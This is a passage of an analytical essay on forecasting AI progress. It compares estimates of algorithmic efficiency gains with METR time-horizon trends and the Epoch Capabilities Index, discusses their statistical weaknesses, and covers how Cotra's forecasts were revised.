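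Six models held the efficiency record in turn, starting with AlexNet. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, and by 2019 EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less. A 44-fold gain in seven years means the required compute halved about every 16 months, or efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year.

Some of the details were arbitrary. AlexNet's accuracy was almost at its final level after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. That would have changed the halving time by only a month or two. The choice of task made a much bigger difference:

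| Task | Gain | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, AlexNet's accuracy | 44-fold | 7 years | 16 months |
| Images, accuracy of a better 2015 model | 10-fold | 4 years | 17 months |
| Translation | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
| Go | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 (a video game) | 5-fold | 2 months | 25 days |

Hernandez and Brown warned that the last two rows mostly reflect single research groups over short periods. They also thought 44-fold probably underestimated progress in image classification, because their measurement starts with AlexNet and so leaves out the ideas that made AlexNet possible. Reaching the same accuracy by scaling up 2011 methods might have taken far more compute, but nobody had tried.

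### Cotra's forecast and its scorecard

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, *Biological Anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the world, partly by comparison with the human brain. It then projected when developers would have that much. For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on the 16-month halving time but lengthened it to between two and three years, which means efficiency grows about 1.3-fold a year.

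Cotra had sensible reasons to expect slower progress toward transformative AI than on ImageNet. Large groups of researchers had been optimizing directly for ImageNet, which nobody could do for a transformative AI that did not exist yet. Such an AI might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model. The image data covered a longer period than the data for any other machine-learning task in Hernandez and Brown's paper, but they were a narrow sample. If she had started from the paper's translation result, her initial estimate of efficiency growth would have been fourfold a year.

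Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy extended the approach by letting AI speed up AI research. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. According to Astral Codex Ten, this version moved the median date for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially all human cognitive work) from 2053 to 2043.

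In 2025, John Crox compared the inputs to these models with newer estimates from Epoch AI. The models used 3.6-fold annual growth in effective compute, while the newer figure was 10.7-fold. The newer figure combines 3.6-fold growth in physical compute with threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency. The two 3.6-fold figures match only by coincidence. On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's low rate for algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall. At 10.7-fold a year, Davidson's 10,000-fold gap takes about four years to cross instead of seven.

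With Crox's inputs, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to corrected growth rates. Faster growth does account for much of the shift, but on its own it moved the date only to late 2034. The rest came from lowering the effective compute required for full automation, based on a rough estimate that AI systems in 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks.

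### Where the 22,000-fold gain comes from

The scorecard compares one estimate of algorithmic progress with another, because nobody can read the true rate off a dial. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, produced the best-known estimate for language models. They did not retrain old and new models to a common target. Instead, they collected published results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula for each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text:

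loss = A / (N · e^(a·t))^α + B / (D · e^(b·t))^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and t is the model's publication date in years. The formula treats better algorithms as if they enlarged the model and its dataset by a fixed percentage each year. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so efficiency grows at the combined rate a + b. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

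Compounding that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives the often-quoted gain of 22,000-fold. Some later papers give the period as 2012 to 2023, which is the range of the dataset. Compounding also magnifies the uncertainty. Over nine years, a halving time of 14 months would produce a gain of about 200-fold, and a halving time of 5 months would produce a gain of about 3 million-fold. Ho and colleagues called their own extrapolation naive and noted that they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data.

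The formula also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions, and those in which the scaling exponents changed over time predicted held-out results almost as well as the preferred version. We therefore can't learn much from the data about whether better algorithms help small and large models equally.

Different methods can give different estimates even for the same task. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* gave a halving time of 16 months for image models, while *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) used a statistical approach like the one above and estimated 9 months. The second estimate has a 95% interval of 3.6 to 25 months, so the two results are compatible, but extrapolating them over ten years gives 180-fold progress from the first and 10,000-fold from the second.

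### Selection bias

Compute and algorithms improved together, so a regression can easily attribute the effect of one to the other, much as metabolism and lifespan looked directly linked because both vary with body mass. Adding the date to the regression does not fully solve this. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, observes that the formula treats all developers' algorithms as equally good on a given date. Some developers have better algorithms than others, and this may affect how much compute and data they choose to use.

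Whitfill illustrates the problem with a simplified version in which only data limits performance:

ln(loss) = ln B − β · ln D − β_year · t − β · ε

The new term, ε, is how far a developer's algorithms are ahead of or behind the trend. A researcher who cannot observe ε has to leave it out. The estimated growth rate of efficiency is β_year / β, where β is the benefit of more data, so underestimating β makes algorithms seem to improve faster than they do.

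A regression can underestimate the effect of data if developers with better algorithms use less of it. Suppose one company can release the leading model with a modest dataset, while a rival with worse algorithms needs a huge one to get similar results. The regression will then show little effect from data. If the companies with the best algorithms also collect the most data, however, the regression will overestimate the effect of data and underestimate algorithmic progress.

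Whitfill's evidence for an overestimate is that β is about 0.37 in experiments with fixed algorithms but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' regression. The ratio suggests that the rate of progress is overstated about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and acknowledges that the two studies could differ for many other reasons.

One of those reasons probably explains much of the gap. The experimental formula includes a floor, which is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The preferred version of the regression has no floor. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study of how to scale language models fitted this formula:

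loss = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), doubling the data reduces the part of the loss that depends on data by 18%, but the total loss by only 2.7%. Someone who ignored the floor and fitted a simple power law to the total loss would get an exponent of about 0.04 instead of 0.28. For a model with a hundredth as many parameters and training tokens, the apparent exponent would be about 0.09.

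Ignoring the floor shrinks β_year and β by roughly the same proportion, so it should have little effect on their ratio, the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues checked this and found that including a floor made no practical difference to their halving times. The ninefold figure is therefore weak evidence about the size of the bias.

The underlying objection is still good. Whitfill simulated data with a true rate of 45% a year, using the real dates and dataset sizes. The regression estimated 93% when the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much developers differ, but a bias of about twofold in either direction would change a forecast by years.

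Researchers can reduce this bias by measuring the effect of compute only among models with the same algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) does this with three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each in four sizes. It combines scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, calculates how much capability rose with compute within each generation, and attributes the rest of the improvement at the frontier to algorithms. Its central estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year.

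This comparison is cleaner, but it rests on only twelve models. The estimated growth is fourfold a year using the LLaMA 2 models and twentyfold using the LLaMA 3.1 models, with a full uncertainty range of 1-fold to 50-fold. The calculation also assumes that efficiency gains are the same at every scale.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by taking a small modern transformer and replacing one component at a time, such as the method for representing word positions, with an older version. Most of the modern components each saved less than half the compute. All the changes together, including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, made the model 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the individual gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, so the gains partly overlapped.

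Other studies suggest further gains of about twofold from "mixture of experts" models (which use only part of the network for each token), up to threefold from better data, and 1.6-fold from better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying all the gains together gives about 76-fold at small scale, and 22,000-fold is about 290 times larger than that.

Most of the missing gain could come from innovations that help large models more than small ones. The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss, and fitted a power law to each design. The remaining loss fell as compute to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for transformers. A transformer can therefore match an LSTM trained with C operations by using a number of operations proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The transformer's advantage grows as C^0.28, almost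 doubling with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

The experiments show this directly over a limited range. Reducing the LSTM's adjusted loss from 3.4 to 2.5 took about 100 times as much compute, and the transformer's advantage over it grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. By contrast, an early-style transformer had an exponent of −0.089, close to that of the modern transformer, so the smaller changes since 2017 seem to help about equally at every scale.

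The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide their compute between a larger model and more data. An influential 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models, whereas the Chinchilla study recommended increasing model size and data equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much less efficient the older advice was, rather than measuring it in an experiment. They assumed that developers had followed each recommendation in turn, which is uncertain.

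They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model's training compute in 2023:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold |
| Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000-fold, but within the uncertainty of the earlier estimate. It amounts to growth of about 2.1-fold a year since 2012.

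### Extrapolating from 29 million parameters

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. The largest transformer run used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, by the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token. The 2023 figures therefore extend the fitted lines to more than 60,000 times that compute.

A small error in the slopes would greatly change the total gain over that distance. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, and the lines still matched the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP, the gain would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold, respectively. The statistical margin on each exponent is only about ±0.001, but it does not account for errors from poor tuning or from a line that bends outside the measured range.

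The transformer's exponent is better supported than the LSTM's, since an independent study found values between 0.092 and 0.106. The researchers found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that more thorough tuning might have improved the LSTM results. If tuning helped mostly at larger sizes, the transformer's advantage would grow more slowly with scale.

The Chinchilla calculation is also unreliable at large scale. The formula that gives a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gives about 60 at 2 × 10^25, the estimated training compute of GPT-4. A similar calculation by Ho and colleagues in 2024 gave only a factor of two to four for the largest models of the time. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the estimates of its exact size are not dependable.

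### Progress compared with what?

If a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which old algorithm is the reference. Suppose a developer adopts a mixture-of-experts transformer and then changes only the amount of compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year. The developer's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows about 63% a year, because transformers benefit more from scale, while the advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold.

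Gundlach and colleagues conclude that rising compute, rather than a steady flow of discoveries, may be responsible for most of the measured progress in algorithmic efficiency. That progress still required inventions such as the transformer, but an invention from 2017 can keep raising measured efficiency for years as compute grows. If they are right, a forecaster who assumes that efficiency will triple every year regardless of compute would be too optimistic if compute grows slowly.

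Cunningham and colleagues, however, report that algorithmic progress reduced the time needed to train a model to the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year at a fixed and now very modest level of performance. The switch from LSTMs to transformers cannot explain this, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. Researchers may have optimized for this target directly, as Cotra worried they had with ImageNet, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that small models have gained little from recent research.

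Even researchers who have found scale dependence sometimes use a single rate for convenience. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare frontier models with models trained on a fixed budget, and assume that both get the same yearly gain from better algorithms. They prove that the two groups' scores eventually converge on metrics with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test. The proof holds for any two positive growth rates of effective compute, so the scores would still converge if algorithmic progress were slower at small scale, but the cheaper models would take longer to catch up.

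### Was Cotra's rate too low?

Cotra's rate of 1.3-fold a year looks much too low on Crox's scorecard, but about right or even too high once Whitfill's first-pass correction is applied to Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate. The correction divides their growth rate by nine, which gives about 1.12-fold a year. Whitfill derived it only for data efficiency, however, and applying it to that part of the growth alone gives roughly 1.2- to 1.3-fold.

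According to Astral Codex Ten, the gap to be closed in Cotra's forecast was about twelve orders of magnitude. The table shows how long closing it would take at various constant rates of growth in algorithmic efficiency, if physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as in the scorecard.

| Source of the rate | Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
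| Whitfill's correction, applied to the whole rate | 1.12-fold | 4.0-fold | 20 |
| Cotra | 1.3-fold | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7-fold | 6.1-fold | 15 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 7.6-fold | 14 |
| Crox's scorecard | 3.0-fold | 10.7-fold | 12 |
| LLaMA comparison | 6-fold | 22-fold | 9 |

Cotra's own date was later than the table implies, partly because her growth rates levelled off over time.

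The scorecard's threefold figure can't settle the disagreement because it is not an independent observation. Crox took it from Epoch AI, where Ho and several co-authors worked, and it matches the estimate from the regression that Whitfill criticizes.

The speed of AI progress since 2020 doesn't show how fast algorithmic efficiency grew either. Training compute rose about 64-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Effective compute rose about 1,400-fold if efficiency grew threefold a year, and about 90-fold if it grew 1.12-fold a year. The improvement in capability is the same in both cases, and only the amount of effective compute needed to produce it differs.

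For a target such as "two more jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4", both accounts therefore give the same date if compute and algorithmic efficiency keep growing at their past rates. They give different dates if the target is a fixed amount of compute, as in Cotra's comparison with the brain, or if growth in compute slows. Suppose compute has been growing fivefold a year and then stops growing. If efficiency grows threefold a year, effective compute would continue to grow at 41% of its former pace on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grows only 1.12-fold a year, effective compute would grow at 7% of its former pace. If most efficiency gains depend on growing compute, the 41% figure would be too high.

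Scale dependence also changes which rate Cotra needed. She started from the compute that would be required with 2020 algorithms, so gains over LSTMs were irrelevant. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the gain from 2020 to 2023 is between 3.7-fold, if only the Chinchilla change came after 2020, and about 9.6-fold, if all the smaller changes did too. That is 1.5- to 2.1-fold a year, excluding better data and improvements after initial training. Together with the GPT-2 result, this range suggests that Cotra's rate was too low, though probably by less than the scorecard implies.

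A more decisive test would take the best training methods from years such as 2019, 2022 and 2026, tune each one carefully, and train models with them at several scales. Forecasters can reasonably use one rate if the newer methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, but they need to forecast algorithms and compute together if the savings grow with scale. Whitfill suggests assigning compute or algorithms at random, or finding events that change how much compute developers use without affecting the quality of their algorithms. A delayed chip delivery might be such an event. Cunningham and colleagues also ask AI companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, because any efficiency estimate depends on this figure and outside researchers now have to guess it.

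## Doubling times and slopes for AI capability

Forecasters who distrust estimates of training compute and efficiency can instead measure what models can do. Finding a unit is difficult because a test score can't exceed 100%, and ten extra points may be a large advance on one test and a small one on another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take people. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects it to succeed half the time.

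### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task against the clock, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable timings for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.
2. It runs each AI about six times on every task, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.
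3. For each AI, it fits a logistic curve, in which the chance of success p falls from near 1 to near 0 as the human time t increases: ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t).
4. The time horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses 50%, which is 2^(α/β).
5. METR plots the horizons against release dates on a logarithmic axis and fits a straight line through the leading models. The slope gives the doubling time.

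Suppose an AI has α = 4 and β = 0.5, with t in minutes. Its 50% horizon is 2^8, or 256 minutes. Its predicted chance of success is 73% on a 64-minute task and 27% on a 1,024-minute task. Its 80% horizon is only 37 minutes, so an employer who needs reliable work should not plan around the 256-minute figure.

The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the longest take people about 30 hours. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and an AI that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person. The people METR timed were new to each project, as a freelancer would be, and someone who already knew the code would have been faster. An AI's chance of success can be far from 50% on individual tasks near its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours,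 it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From seven months to 131 days

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR revised its task set, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models, but the doubling times for more recent periods changed much more.

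The last column of the table shows when an AI would reach a horizon of 160 hours (four working weeks) at each rate. The projections start from METR's estimate of 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

| Period and tasks | Doubling time (days) | Growth per year | 160-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, old or new tasks | 196 | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 | 4.6-fold | February 2028 |
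| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 | 6.9-fold | August 2027 |
| Since 2024, old tasks | 109 | 10-fold | May 2027 |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 | 17-fold | February 2027 |

These dates are 17 months apart, although they all come from one organisation's measurements of much the same models. Most of the revised horizons were within METR's earlier margins of error. But the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for the newer GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so measure a slightly different trend.

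The rate also seems to have risen. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR prefers an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That is a good reason to reject those two curves, but it doesn't show that the exponential rate stayed constant.

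*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the January revision, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, and they can't keep up that pace once it makes up a sizable share of their compute. Forecasters can therefore track that share as well as the trend line.

METR corrected its estimates again in March 2026, after finding a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. In May it added an estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its test suite had too few long tasks that the best models still failed, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. It also had no estimates for some recent leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

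METR published a new update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that measuring these capabilities is also becoming more difficult. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer tasks and the exponential trend continues. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days) and says models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. (Both articles say that the original chart showed a doubling about every four months, but METR's figure in March 2025 was seven.)

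### Does the fitting method guarantee a straight line?

*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by the LessWrong user shash42, argues that the exponential trend follows "almost tautologically" from the logistic curve. The post shows that each AI's overall score and the task lengths are enough to recover much the same trend, even without data on which tasks the AI solved.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose the tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 second to 30 hours, a range of 16.7 doublings, and an AI solves everything below its horizon h and nothing above it. If s is the share of tasks it solves, then:

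log₂(h) = log₂(1 second) + 16.7 · s

Every increase of six percentage points in the score therefore doubles the horizon. A commenter on the post gives scores of 66% for OpenAI's o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Opus 4.5. By this formula, Opus 4.5 should have 2.8 times the horizon of o3 and 1.8 times that of GPT-5. METR's estimates at the time gave ratios of 3.1 and 2.1, so the horizon is close to being the score in different units.

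But the formula doesn't include dates, so the line is straight only if scores rise by about the same number of points each year. If models had gained 12 points in one year, 6 in the next and 3 in the year after, the same method would have produced a line that clearly flattened. The steady rise METR found is therefore an empirical result about the models and the chosen tasks.

METR staff replied similarly in the comments. One, speaking personally, replaced the logistic curve with a crude straight-line fit and still found exponential growth. Another reader estimated success rates separately at each task length, without assuming an overall curve, and got a similar trend with wider margins of error. The post's author then accepted that the choice of curve probably didn't matter.

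METR's choice of models has some effect on the trend. It leaves out any model that does worse than its predecessors, so the line can only go up. This doesn't determine how steep the line is or whether it bends. METR says it publishes every estimate for a public model that it considers reliable, which would rule out dropping models because their results are inconvenient. However, it can't test every model, and it prioritizes those whose results are relevant to the risks of autonomous AI.

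The concern about the choice of tasks held up better in the discussion. In 2025 the leading models had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's original set had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of which were cybersecurity contests. Developers were also training their models heavily on programming and machine learning, the subjects that METR tests. The trend may therefore partly reflect where developers put their effort, and progress on other work could be slower.

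### Equal multiples are not equal steps

The straight line on METR's plot makes it easy to treat every doubling as the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by a fixed amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data, using item-response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students at the same time.

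The relationship was close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult for the AIs than one that takes two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's approach did, mainly for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

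A flat stretch could make steady progress look like a sudden acceleration. Suppose an AI's ability rises at a constant rate that normally doubles its horizon every six months, but each doubling between 2 and 30 minutes takes only a quarter as much extra ability as usual. The horizon would cross that range in six months instead of almost two years. A steep stretch would make steady progress look like a slowdown. Nguyen and Fithian point out that nobody knows the shape of the relationship beyond about 30 hours, where forecasters most want to extend the line.

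They do not dispute the exponential growth itself. Their method estimates each AI's ability without using release dates, and the rescaled estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R-squared of 0.996). METR's plot may therefore be a good record of ability even if its vertical axis does not quite measure time.

They also found that an AI got the same result on all its attempts at a task 83% of the time. If the attempts were independent, this would happen about 60% of the time. A researcher therefore learns much less from six attempts at one task than from single attempts at six different tasks.

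Errors in the human times affect estimates of the time horizons more than estimates of their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

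The doubling time is more stable because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the line up or down without changing its slope. But an error that affects only the long tasks would change the slope. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, METR's estimates rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes, or one doubling every 151 days. If the true figure for Opus 4.5 were 160 minutes because METR's experts had overestimated how long the long tasks take, the doubling time would be 179 days. ErnestScribbler could not test the related possibility that METR had assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks.

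### Different work, different rates

METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The measure barely works in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies in which human time poorly predicted whether an AI could answer questions about videos or do a broad range of paid work. If longer tasks are not harder for an AI, the task length at which it succeeds half the time means little.

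AI time horizons have grown faster on mathematical puzzles than on METR's tasks. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, used 50 problems from a website that combines mathematics with programming. They measured each problem's difficulty by its five fastest human solutions, and found that the 50% horizon of the leading models doubled about every 75 days. At that rate, the horizon would grow 29-fold in a year, compared with 6.9-fold at METR's doubling time of 131 days. The best models had horizons of 2.5 to 4.3 hours in April 2026.

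Holmes and Schmitt call the 75-day figure descriptive, and a forecaster should not rely on it for long. The problems appeared over less than a year, and many older models attempted only the earlier ones. Holmes and Schmitt also took the human times from the fastest solvers, because the website starts its clock when it publishes a problem and other solvers may have started late. An average mathematician would take longer, so using average times would raise the horizons.

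The same study tested whether the amount of text a model generates per correct answer follows a power law in the time people take to solve the problem. For three of the strongest models, the exponent ranged from 0.47 to 0.72, so a problem that takes people ten times longer needs about three to five times as much text. For GPT-5.4, one of these models, the exponent fell from 0.75 to 0.51 when the minimum success rate for including a problem was raised from 25% to 75%.

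AI time horizons on everyday work at AI companies seem to be much shorter than METR-style estimates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons inferred from a general capability index. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. Naam also estimates that the frontier had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes.

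The gap with OpenAI becomes four times larger if the comparison uses the best model available instead of the same model. METR also did not measure the 26.7 hours, which is an extrapolation. Naam discusses another objection, that an 80% threshold is very sensitive to impossible tasks. If a quarter of the tasks that employees give an AI are impossible or badly specified, no AI can reach 80% at any task length.

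The gap remains large at lower success rates. OpenAI's November 2026 report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two hours for real research tasks, compared with about a working week on METR's new set. Both measures show rapid progress, but they imply very different dates for automating a research team.

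METR's November update included some tasks that are hard to score automatically. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. One likely reason, according to Newsroom America, is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

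Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast assumed slow algorithmic progress, made new predictions on 14 January 2026. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was higher, at 24 hours, because progress might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

Cotra withdrew the forecast seven weeks later. Her *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. She now expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

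Cotra's revision was mostly a change of growth rate. The horizon has to double about every 180 days to go from 5 hours in November 2025 to 24 hours at the end of 2026, and every 93 days to reach 100 hours by the same date. She had in effect moved from roughly METR's long-run rate to its rate since 2024, and her forecast more than quadrupled.

One new measurement would be weak evidence for such a change. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end would mean no progress since Opus 4.5, and the upper end would mean the horizon had doubled every three weeks. Cotra said she did not take the 12-hour figure literally and gave more weight to results on individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once, and AI agents had built web browsers and compilers that would take a person weeks or months.

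The November reports suggest that the first forecast was too low and the second may have been too high. Starting from Opus 4.5, doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days give horizons of 19, 36 and 89 hours respectively by 20 November 2026. A working week of about 40 hours is closest to the 36-hour figure and matches the top of Cotra's January range. This comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks again and developers have released models newer than GPT-6 Astra.

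Cotra also doubted that the unit would remain meaningful for long tasks. A team can split a month-long software project into parts, though it can't usefully split the debugging of one failed test. If an AI can reliably do two-week tasks and also divide up larger projects, it may be able to work on projects of almost any length. The horizon could then rise sharply without an equally large increase in ability. METR tries to avoid this by excluding tasks that people could easily split, such as a set of 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems, but the same rule would exclude most real 1,000-hour projects.

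### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one number for each model, like the scale used to compare Meta's LLaMA models, and doesn't use human time. It can therefore cover more kinds of work than METR's tasks, but a point on the index doesn't correspond to an amount of time or money. Because the index has no natural zero, its trend is expressed in points per year rather than as a doubling time.

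Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year. If the highest score also rose at that rate before September 2024, someone extending the old trend would have expected a rise of 12 points over the next two years. The actual rise was about 28. The old trend did not hold because developers found a new way to improve their models, and no one could have predicted from the earlier scores when that would happen.

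Scores rose above even the steeper line in November 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 a few days later. Five points is about four months of progress at 14 points a year. High scores from two developers are better evidence of a faster pace than one, but the jump could be temporary, and it will take several more releases to tell. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

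Anthropic's unreleased models provide more evidence of a change in slope. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found progress at the company since October 2025 was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR measured this partly with an internal version of the index. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the result.

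Forecasters can check how much the published graph depends on the choice of models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used Claude to redraw it with only the public models, only the Opus models, or only the largest family at each date. Another version leaves out the Sonnet models, and there dprkay fits a sudden jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. dprkay accepts METR's argument that a jump alone can't explain the data. But forecasters should still leave a one-time jump out of a yearly growth rate, because including it means expecting the jump to repeat.

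A lasting acceleration would have a plausible cause, because METR attributes most of it to AI systems doing AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be speeding up researchers' labour. Progress comes from both better algorithms and growth in training compute, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because each further discovery takes more work than the last.

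On this account, there is no reason to expect progress to settle at twice its old rate. Better models would speed up research further, while harder discoveries and limited compute would slow it down, and the slope would depend on which effect grew faster. Even if the new pace holds steady, METR's interval leaves a wide range of dates. Two years of progress at the old rate would take about 18 months at 1.3 times that rate, and 8 months at three times.

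## Whether the lesson from biology applies to AI forecasts

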